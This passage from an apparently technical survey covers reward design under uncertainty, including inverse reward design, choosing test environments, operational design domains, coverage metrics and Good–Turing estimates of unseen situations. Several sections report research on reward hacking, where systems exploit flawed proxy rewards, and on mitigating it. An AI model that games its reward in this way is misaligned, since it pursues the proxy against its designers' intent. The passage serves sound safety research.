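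Another natural reference point is what would happen without the robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the value of this outcome the *baseline value* and uses it as the threshold between helpful and harmful performance. The paper proposes it for defining catastrophes, but it would also suit the delivery robot's planning. If every route might be worse than letting a person carry the parcel, the robot should probably leave the parcel alone.

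The planner must also choose whether to find the worst case for a whole route or separately for each step. Suppose a route crosses one wet cell and one gravel cell, and the designer penalizes either water or gravel by 10, but not both. The worst case for the whole route is a penalty of 10, while adding the worst cases for each step gives 20, which is impossible under either candidate reward. In Lavaland, the step-by-step version was nevertheless much more robust. The robot worked from a limited sample of candidates, and the sample was more likely to include a separate bad case for each terrain than a single candidate that was bad for all of them.

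### Separate rewards for separate environments

So far the designer has written one reward for all the tests. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a different reward for each environment and then combine them:

P(θ | proxies, environments) ∝ P(θ) × P(proxy 1 | θ, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | θ, environment 2) × …

Each factor comes from the designer model above. Suppose the designer sets g = 30 in world A, where the robot should avoid the lawn, and g = 1 in world B, where it should cross the lawn. Neither value works in both worlds, and their average of 15.5 fails in world B. But the routes in the two worlds together imply a g between 2 and 6, so the combined posterior favors those values if the designer is reasonably skilled. The robot then plans with the average of the posterior.

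Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of tuning one reward for all of them. Thirty people recruited online adjusted sliders for a robot in five grid worlds, and another 60 did so for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting robots also had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments, where regret is the difference between the intended reward that the best possible behavior would earn and what the robot earned.

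Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the inference instead of the separate rewards. To check this, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. This lowered the regret from single rewards, but writing separate rewards still led to significantly less regret.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain, and there was little difference when each contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was no longer significant, although regret was still lower overall. Environments where only a narrow range of rewards produced the right behavior were harder for participants but more informative, because success there ruled out more alternative rewards.

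The studies also made the task easier than real reward design by showing participants the route the robot should take. A real designer has to decide what good behavior looks like, and can get that wrong. The method also does not help with a feature that is missing from every environment, such as wet floors, which appear in neither world A nor world B.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each reward is independent evidence. If the designer copies a mistaken weight from one environment to the next, the robot will count the mistake twice. Multiplying can also produce nonsense when the evidence conflicts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, use the example of Alice, who asks for avocado toast but nearly always eats cake, so at least one method of inferring her preferences must be wrong.

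Suppose two sources give these likelihoods for three possible lawn penalties:

| | g = 1 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Source 2 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 |

With equal priors, the posterior probability of g = 5 is 82%, although each source makes it ten times less likely than the value that source best supports. If one source is wrong, it would be better to remain uncertain between 1 and 10.

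Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose simulating the behavior that two conflicting rewards produce, mixing it, and inferring a single reward that would explain the mixture. They repeat this with different proportions. Planning with any of the inferred rewards then does at least as well, judged by the intended reward, as planning with the worse of the two originals. In a variant, each reward weight can come from either original independently, which accounts for more kinds of mistakes.

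They tested both versions in a small cooking world where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both slightly favored pasta. Under the original method, a robot that tried to keep its options open made dough, since each reward strongly favored something made from dough. Under the variant, given the same evidence, it left the flour alone, because the designer might have been wrong about both cake and toast and really wanted pasta. Which behavior is better depends on how much the designer trusts what the two rewards agree on.

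### How the inference can go wrong

The intended reward may not be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that receives each terrain type as a color code. A weighted sum of red, green and blue values probably can't express which terrains the designer likes, so inference won't find the right weights. Similarly, no value of w is right for the delivery robot if the designer minds wet floors only when the robot then tracks water onto the carpet. In principle, the method also works with nonlinear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only a prior over rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. But a larger set of candidates makes the calculation harder and usually leaves more of them consistent with the tests.

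Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop a more general version of this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and so is an agent with suitably limited capabilities. Their argument probably also applies to inverse reward design if the robot stops learning about the reward after deployment. A robot that averages the possible rewards then maximizes one fixed reward, and a cautious robot that gives each route its worst score also has one fixed score per route. This is a reason to let the robot keep asking the designer for more evidence.

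Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that stays away from lava will also stay away from an unexpected pot of gold. A delivery robot might avoid a new covered walkway because no test included one. In a place where almost everything is new, it might do nothing useful. Again, asking the designer would help, but only if the robot can wait for an answer.

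The designer model treats mistakes as random, but real designers often repeat the same kind of mistake. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants g = 3 but writes g = 1 and records only whether the parcel arrives. The robot crosses the lawn in world A and the designer approves. With β = 1 and equal odds for the two values, as before, the robot gives g = 1 a probability of 73%. At β = 5, the probability is more than 99%. A higher β means the robot assumes a more skilled designer, so it is more confident in misreading the oversight as a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left models of biased designers and experiments with real people for later work.

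Treating the proxy as evidence can also lead to the opposite mistake, where the robot ignores something the designer got right. Suppose the designer thought about wet floors and deliberately wrote w = 10, but never tested a wet map. The behavior in world A would have been the same with w = 0, so the robot still gives each value a probability of 50%. In world C, an averaging robot then takes the wet route, while a robot that followed the written formula would stay dry.

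One solution is to use a prior that favors the written weights. If the robot gives the written w = 10 a probability of 90%, the wet route has an average total penalty of 13 and the robot avoids it. But if the designer forgot about wet floors and the formula contains w = 0 by default, the same rule gives w = 0 a probability of 90%. The wet route's average total penalty is then 5, so the robot would choose it over a 6-step dry route. The prior needs to distinguish weights that the designer chose deliberately from those that nobody considered. The formula doesn't contain this information, so the designer would have to record it separately.

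A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, while acknowledging that there would be no universal answer. The question matters most for inert components, where the robot has only the prior to rely on, and much less for weights that the tests constrain tightly.

### Worst-case planning on larger problems

In Lavaland, the robot had to solve many planning problems exactly, which is impractical in complex environments. Later work on larger problems has mostly kept the idea of planning under an uncertain reward but replaced the designer model with something easier to compute.

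*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree, or when several simulated annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in experiments that included grid worlds and simulated walking robots. The method assumes the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or annotators disagree, so it would miss a mistake they all share. It doesn't use a record of test environments.

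Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, come closer to inverse reward design. They start from a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the intended reward have a correlation of r over the situations it encounters. They then train a system to do as well as possible under the worst reward that satisfies this assumption. After rescaling the proxy to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the system maximizes

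r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E[proxy]²)

Here E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and D measures how much the time it spends in each state and action differs from the reference policy's. When r = 1, the second term disappears and the system only maximizes the proxy. Lowering r increases the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

The correlation doesn't limit the reward in states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. These states are like the wet floors in worlds A and B. The theorem that guarantees an improvement over the reference policy applies only to policies that avoid such states.

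Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, a grid world with tomato plants, and language model training. In the pandemic task, the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, which had a high weight in the reward used as the true one. Their method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that maximizes the proxy while staying close to the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. These tests are a considerable advance on Lavaland, but the "true" reward was still another formula or model. In the language model task, it was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the proxy was one with 70 million.

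A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when that assumption held, but its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features absent from training. The general version lost little performance in that case. The linear analysis is still useful for diagnosis because it gives the feature weights that would be worst for a trained policy. A developer can use these weights to find the parts of the proxy that most need checking.

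The method needs a value for r, which nobody can measure without knowing the intended reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Since r also defines which rewards count as possible, a good worst-case score at one value doesn't guarantee a good score at another. They partly addressed this by testing the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several correlations. The general version did well across a wide range of correlations.

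Some trained policies still entered states that the reference policy had never visited. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how much time the policies spent in such states. Longer training of the neural network that detects unfamiliar states made these visits much rarer. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network found no unfamiliar states, but the researchers caution that it may have missed them.

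## Choosing the next test environment

After worlds A and B, the delivery robot's designer knows that the lawn penalty g is between 2 and 6, but has learned nothing about the wet-floor penalty w. Another test is useful only if the rewards that still fit lead to different routes in it. If crossing the lawn saves one step, the test is useless, because the robot goes around the lawn for every g between 2 and 6. A lawn that saves four steps is better, because the robot crosses it if g is below 4 and avoids it if g is above 4. To learn about w, the designer needs a test environment with a wet floor.

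Even a wet floor helps only if the dry detour is the right length. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the shortest route takes 4 steps and crosses one wet cell. If the dry route takes 20 steps, the robot should go through the water under either value, so the test reveals almost nothing.

The usual way to rank tests is by *expected information gain*:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for two equally likely options and 0 for certainty. The second term is the average uncertainty that would remain after the designer's answer. With the earlier model of an error-prone designer and β = 1, the gains are:

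| Test map | Best route if w = 0 | Best route if w = 10 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puddle | same | same | 0 bits |
| Dry route of 5 steps | wet | dry | 0.53 bits |
| Dry route of 10 steps (world C) | wet | dry | 0.92 bits |
| Dry route of 20 steps | wet | wet | 0.001 bits |

The 5-step detour is less informative than world C because a designer who doesn't mind wet floors would still choose the dry route 27% of the time when it is only one step longer.

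### Asking the designer to compare rewards

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues use information gain to choose questions about a single environment. For each question, the designer picks which of a few reward functions produces the best behavior. Even if all of them are wrong, the answer shows which of the inferior options the designer prefers, whereas ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behavior is best in that environment.

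In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She penalizes only price and layovers, but the assistant still picks the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The program then offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. One picks an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. Alice prefers the first, which is evidence that she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight was the best one available.

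The program can give the designer two kinds of query. A *discrete query* is a short list of reward functions. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program starts with one function and repeatedly adds whichever raises the expected gain the most. A *feature query* fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set the remaining few, for example by moving a slider and watching how the behavior changes.

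The researchers tested both with simulated designers in two settings: a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The program usually started with a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments.

In a smaller version with 10,000 candidates, even random short lists led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after only five questions. Long lists were more informative at first, but short ones reached lower regret in the end. Choosing the lists by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and building them one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists. All the designers made mistakes at exactly the rate the program assumed, so results with real people would probably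 be worse.

One experiment shows a weakness of information gain. The intended reward included interactions between features, but the program assumed a simple weighted sum. It became very certain about the reward, yet its regret stayed high. Information gain measures how fast a program narrows down its own list of candidates, which helps only if the list contains a good one. When the list included candidates with interactions, questions about simple weighted sums were enough to infer the interactions.

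This approach can clarify a weight that had no effect because other components decided the outcome, as with Alice's weight on overnight flights. It can't help with a feature that the training environment lacks, such as wet floors in world A. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing new environments to address it.

### Assisted reward design

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do choose new environments. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few of them. A program then uses inverse reward design to assign probabilities to many candidates for the intended reward. It proposes the environment M with the highest score

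f(M) = H(θ | designs so far) − E[H(θ | designs so far, plus a new one that covers M)]

where θ is the list of weights in the intended reward. The designer sees how the current reward behaves in M and revises it, and the cycle repeats. To save computation, the program looks only one test ahead and assumes that the designer's next reward will be exactly the intended one. The second simplification probably makes tests look more informative than they are, but He and Dragan found that it worked well.

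The program represents its belief with a *particle filter*, a sample of 500 candidate rewards called particles. After each new design, it weights every particle by the probability that a designer who intended that reward would write that design, then draws 500 new particles in proportion to the weights. Suppose half of the delivery robot's particles have w = 0 and half have w = 10, and the designer's formula for world C produces the dry route. That outcome has a probability of 0.25% under w = 0 and 98% under w = 10, so about 499 of the new particles will have w = 10. Redrawing only copies existing particles, so if the correct value disappears early, later evidence can't bring it back without some extra step.

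The designer can revise the reward jointly or independently. In *joint* design, the new reward has to work in every environment so far. For worlds A, B and C, that could mean a g between 2 and 6 and, if the designer wants the robot to stay dry, a w above 6. In *independent* design, the reward has to work only in the newest environment, so g could be anything in world C. Independent design is less work, as Ratner and colleagues found. Joint design produces a single formula that the developer could deploy, but the program counts each revision as new evidence about all the environments it covers. After three rounds, it has counted world A three times, which is too many if the designer simply left g unchanged.

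He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. Varying the starting positions produced about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. In each round, the program compared 64 random development environments, which required solving 32,000 planning problems and took about four minutes.

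Over nine rounds with a simulated designer, choosing environments by information gain led to significantly lower regret than choosing them at random or choosing the most difficult ones, where cars and cones were closest. This was true in both joint and independent design. Some of the useful environments looked easy. In one, the road was rather empty, but the current reward still made the car crash.

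The program tended to find such failures without searching for them directly. This makes sense because if plausible rewards lead to different behavior in an environment, the current reward is more likely to be wrong there.

In a second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed rewards over four rounds with each method. He and Dragan couldn't compute regret without knowing the intended reward, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and speeding. Information gain led to the fewest violations in deployment environments. The experts also rated the environments it proposed as better edge cases than those chosen for difficulty.

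In several of the highest-rated cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision but broke none of the seven rules, so a search for violations would have missed them. The study is encouraging but small. He and Dragan report 36 reward designs in total and don't explain how they were divided among the 14 experts.

### Choosing by regret

Amin and Singh prove that when the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy. The search is much faster when the experimenter can design the environments freely. For the delivery robot, each well-chosen lawn would halve the range of possible values for g, so six lawns would narrow it from 4 to about 0.06.

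If the developer doesn't choose the tasks, as in ordinary use, there is no guarantee of identifying the reward. But *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that a robot corrected after every serious mistake will make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of features and ε is now the loss above which a mistake counts as serious.

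Checking a reward can take even fewer tests than finding one. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that two specially constructed environments are enough to check whether a rational agent's reward is close to the tester's. The tester must be able to build any environment and must already know the correct reward, so the method doesn't work for a designer who has forgotten about wet floors.

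*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) replaces information gain with regret. Its program looks for the environment where the best compromise between the candidate rewards has the highest average loss. In world C, the wet route loses nothing if w = 0 and 4 points if w = 10, for an average of 2. The dry route loses 6 points if w = 0 and nothing if w = 10, for an average of 3. The wet route is the better compromise, so world C scores 2. The score is 0.5 with a 5-step dry route and 0 with a 20-step one, so regret and information gain rank these maps in the same order.

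Information gain and regret favor different tests when the uncertainty has no practical consequences. Suppose the designer knows that w is above 100 and that no detour in the building is longer than 50 steps. Information gain still favors tests that would narrow the range of w, but regret doesn't, because the robot will stay dry whatever the exact value of w. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction when choosing starting states for demonstrations. A program that chooses states to gain information about the reward may request demonstrations from states that the learner already knows to avoid.

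Regret also provides a stopping rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest score in the library is zero, the average of the candidate rewards is optimal in every environment in the library. A developer could use this result to extend the validated region to the entire library if the intended reward is among the candidates.

In one maze experiment, an expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the program had located all three goals and most of the lava. A single fixed maze didn't reveal all the goals because the expert kept going to the same one. Random mazes didn't reveal them all either, and some had no solution, which made the expert's demonstrations there useless.

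The results on harder control tasks were more mixed. The scores below come from environments that the expert never entered, where 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

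Careful selection helped in two tasks, but in the other two the differences were within the margin of error. For all three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), simply using several environments helped. A developer who can't run a search could therefore still gain a lot from varying the tests at random.

### Comparing routes in designed environments

Writing a reward or demonstrating a task takes skill, so in *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) only ask people which of two routes they prefer. Their program draws several different rewards from its current belief, finds the best route under each, and picks the pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative. It also adjusts the environment, for example by changing a road from grass to gravel, to find a more informative pair.

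In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested an earlier version on grids of brick, gravel, sand and grass. On three new grids, the learned rewards led to an average loss of 0.7%, compared with 4.4% for the best existing method. Without the search over environments, the loss was 4.5%. With the search but with routes generated only from the average reward, it was 4.8%, so the benefit came from combining the search with routes generated from more than the average reward.

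The 2026 study also included 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In a delivery task, the rewards learned from designed questions had a median correlation of 0.78 with the correct ones, compared with 0.57 when the questions used random routes in random environments. But in simulations of delivery, the random questions did at least as well as the designed ones. People found the random questions harder to answer, which may explain why the results differed. Tung and colleagues told the participants which preferences to have, such as avoiding asphalt, which gave the study a correct reward to compare with. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works for people who are unsure what they want.

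*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the limits of a single environment also apply to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and corrections. The paper's program therefore uses several environments and repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new constraints on the reward.

With 50 environments, ten of them held out for testing, the program reached zero regret in a simple grid and nearly zero in a lava world. The same number of randomly chosen questions left more regret in both. For demonstrations, the program used an average of 4.9 environments, compared with 6.2 for random selection, so the choice of environments and questions probably mattered more than the number of environments. But the program relies on a teacher who already knows the intended reward, so it is better suited to conveying a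 known preference than to discovering a forgotten one.

### Simulators, features and truthful answers

| Method | What the person provides | What the developer must simulate | List of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Inverse Reward Design* | a choice between rewards | one environment | needed for the questions |
| He and Dragan | a revised reward | every candidate environment | needed, but the designer can extend it |
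| Kleine Buening and colleagues | demonstrations | every candidate environment | not needed |
| Tung and colleagues | a choice between routes | an environment with adjustable settings | needed |
| Larian and colleagues | demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops | every candidate environment | needed |

All five methods assume that people's answers reflect the intended reward, apart from random mistakes. Even a random mistake can be hard to correct when a program chooses the tests. A designer who minds wet floors would wrongly choose the wet route in world C about 2% of the time. The robot would then assign 98% probability to w = 0. Another test with a puddle could provide at most 0.13 bits of information, so the program would probably move on to other questions and leave the mistake uncorrected. Repeating a few important tests regardless of their score would guard against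 random mistakes, but not against a designer who makes the same mistake every time.

### Situations missing from the library

A search over a library can propose only situations that the library can represent. He and Dragan's program could move two cars and two cones to any allowed position, but it couldn't propose a pedestrian or an icy road. They warn that a robot may fail unexpectedly after deployment if the development environments don't include everything it will encounter. The list of candidate rewards has the same limitation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), on training language models to propose experiments, points out that its measure of information gain is exact for the listed hypotheses but not necessarily for all hypotheses of interest.

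Starting from the designer's own reward doesn't solve the problem either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behavior this reward produces with that of an existing reference policy. The comparison can efficiently reveal rewards that a system is already exploiting, but it provides no evidence about w if neither policy ever encounters a wet floor.

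Someone therefore has to add the missing situation by hand, and the search needs both a feature for it and an environment that contains it. If the designer adds the weight w but no puddles, every map has a gain of zero for w, so the developer can at least notice this and list w as untested. If the designer adds puddles but no weight, all the candidate rewards treat wet and dry cells alike. A puddle then adds nothing to a map's score, and the designer will see one only by luck.

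This makes adding the feature the safer first step. In He and Dragan's method, the program then recomputes its belief from all the earlier designs, so the designer doesn't have to repeat them. A new environment is most useful if the designer looks at it directly instead of just adding it to the library, because the designer may not think of wet floors until they see the robot drive through a puddle. Once the feature and the environment are both in place, the search can work out the details. The most informative map with one wet cell for distinguishing w = 0 from w = 10 has a dry route 5 steps longer than the wet one.

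## Measuring which situations the tests covered

Testing gives a developer a list of individual runs. To turn that list into a validated region, the developer has to decide which untested situations count as equivalent to the tested ones. Developers usually describe each run by a few conditions, such as the weather and the type of road, and treat runs with the same conditions as equivalent. They can then count the types of situation the tests included and estimate how often the system will encounter types the tests missed.

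### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles start from the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which they intend the system to work safely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the idea comes from car safety and that the European aviation regulator has adapted it for machine learning. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes an industry standard, OpenODD, that sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (such as other vehicles and pedestrians). The boundaries have to be precise, because if a car has been tested only in drizzle, two testers who disagree about whether drizzle counts as rain will also disagree about whether the car has been tested in rain.

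A developer's tests may cover only part of the declared domain. Suppose a company declares its car fit for dry weather and rain, day and night, and city streets and freeways. These conditions combine into eight types of situation. If every test drive took place in the city, the company has tested at most four of them. It can either add freeway tests or remove freeways from the declared domain until it has tested the car there.

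The training data can differ from both. Dario and colleagues note that, in theory, it may include conditions outside the declared domain and miss some inside it. They also point out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. This makes a complete declaration hardest to write for machine learning systems, which need it most.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios

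The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that can arise even when no part of the vehicle breaks. One source of such hazards is an insufficient specification, like the delivery robot's cost formula, which had no wet-floor term.

The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. *Unknown hazardous scenarios* are the hardest to deal with. The delivery robot's designer has never thought of puddles, so a puddle is one of these scenarios if driving through it could cause harm. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the developer has to evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from the unknown ones is low enough. The standard doesn't give a way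 to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The standard also requires monitoring after release, partly to check whether that risk was estimated accurately.

With statistical testing alone, a company needs about 3 million drives without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million drives at 95% confidence. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work by Amersbach and Winner showing a persistent gap between the number of scenarios that statistical testing requires and the number that developers can feasibly compute. Researchers have proposed measures of coverage as a more practical substitute, but they have not yet settled what counts as adequate coverage.

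### Combinations of conditions

The simplest measure is the share of individual conditions that appear in the tests. *Combinatorial coverage* also considers conditions that appear together. In the definition that *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses, the coverage for combinations of t conditions is

(combinations of t values that appear in the tests) / (all valid combinations of t values)

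The car's three conditions have two values each, which gives 12 possible pairs of values:

| Test | Weather | Time | Road | Pairs that the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | city | dry–day, dry–city, day–city |
| 2 | rain | night | city | rain–night, rain–city, night–city |
| 3 | dry | night | freeway | dry–night, dry–freeway, night–freeway |
| 4 | rain | day | freeway | rain–day, rain–freeway, day–freeway |

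The first three tests cover each individual value but only 9 of the 12 pairs. A car that always brakes too late on a freeway in the rain would pass all three and fail the fourth. Even with the fourth test, the company has tried only four of the eight full combinations. It has tested rain at night, rain on a freeway and a freeway at night, but not a freeway at night in the rain.

As the number of conditions grows, covering every pair takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. Twenty two-valued conditions produce more than a million full combinations but only 760 pairs, and eight well-chosen tests can cover all of those pairs. Using fewer tests is worthwhile if failures rarely depend on many conditions at once. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives some support for this in ordinary software, reporting that interactions between a few parameters account for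 most failures. That is a good reason to test pairs and perhaps triples, but some failures may still need a rarer combination.

The argument is weaker for neural networks. A conventional program that mishandles a combination often fails every time the combination occurs, so one test can be enough. A network may recognize most pedestrians on rainy nights and miss a few, so it needs many tests of the same combination. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the developer also has to divide continuous conditions into a few values. A test in drizzle may therefore count as covering a downpour.

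It helps to report both the share of situation types that the tests covered and the number of tests for each type. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) does both for recorded test drives. Its program sorts segments of each drive into classes, computes the share of possible classes that occurred, and counts the segments in each class.

A developer with deployment logs can make a more direct comparison by calculating what share of the logged combinations never appeared in the tests. Suppose the company releases the car only in the city. Its logs can then contain eight of the 12 pairs. The first three tests miss only one of those eight, rain during the day, so the gap is 12.5%, compared with 25% for the full declared domain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning* proposes the same measure for comparing training data with data from operation.

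### How often each situation occurs

Combinatorial tests give rare and common situations similar weight, which makes their overall pass rate hard to interpret. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that correctly recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. A tester who reverses these proportions measures 86%. In Germany the ratio of dogs to cats is about 3 to 4, so the accuracy on randomly chosen cats and dogs there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results by the real proportions.

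Wiesbrock proposes assigning probabilities to the conditions in the operational design domain. The developer specifies how common each condition is and how some depend on others, as temperature depends on the season. A program then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and draws test cases from them.

Representative sampling makes the pass rate meaningful, but it doesn't replace combinatorial tests. If a situation occurs in one drive in 10,000, a representative sample of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer worried about that situation has to test it on purpose, and should keep the result separate from the overall pass rate.

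### The Good–Turing estimate

A representative sample also provides information about situations that it doesn't contain. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next situation will be of a new type is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

Suppose a company makes 1,000 independent test drives that are a random sample of deployment, and classifies them in much more detail than the table above does. If twelve types of situation appear exactly once, the company can expect about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of future drives to be of a type it hasn't seen.

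If we set aside one of the 1,000 drives at random, its type is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the twelve drives whose type appears only once, which has a probability of 1.2%. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample of 999 drives, and one more drive makes little difference. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a bound on the resulting bias, which is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 drives.

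Chance affects the estimate more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's worst-case mean squared error as about 0.61/n for n samples. For 1,000 drives, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. The error is probably smaller when only twelve types appear once, but another 1,000 drives could easily have produced eight such types or sixteen. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find formulas that also count types seen twice, three times and so on. Their mean squared error was roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

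A single test drive is weak evidence too, so a developer may want to know how often the system will meet types that the tests barely covered. The probability that the next drive belongs to a type seen exactly once is about twice the number of types seen exactly twice, divided by the number of drives. If nine types appear twice in 1,000 drives, this is 18/1,000, or 1.8%. Together with the unseen types, 3% of future drives would be of a type with fewer than two tests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this kind of threshold to machine learning systems and sets the required number of examples according to how reliable the system has to be.

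All of this fails if the tests aren't a random sample of deployment. Suppose it never snows in the city where the company tests, but 10% of deployment drives take place in snow. The figure of 1.2% is still a fair estimate for further drives in the test city. If the other 90% of deployment resembles the tests, the true share of unseen types is

0.9 × 1.2% + 10% = 11.1%

The test record doesn't show the difference. The drives also have to be independent. If the company repeats every drive under the same conditions, no type appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, even though the company has seen nothing new. Environments that a program selected for their expected information gain aren't a random sample either, so a developer who uses them needs a separate set of random tests for this estimate.

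### Good–Turing estimates in software testing

Software testers have used the estimate to decide when to stop testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that runs other software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest, with each path through the software as a species. The number of paths that only one input has taken indicates how likely the next input is to find a new path. This probability is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug, provided that tests reveal a bug as soon as they reach it.

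A simple fuzzer makes random sampling easier to arrange, because it draws every input from the same distribution. But the estimate applies to the fuzzer's inputs, and users may supply quite different ones.

The basic formula can be badly wrong when a single run covers many items. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the items are blocks of code. After 99 runs, four blocks have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The next run enters a long, rarely used part of the program and raises the number of such blocks to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the *runs* that contain at least one block seen exactly once. There are three of these, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the method's median error was a fifth of the basic formula's, and a tester who used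 the new estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

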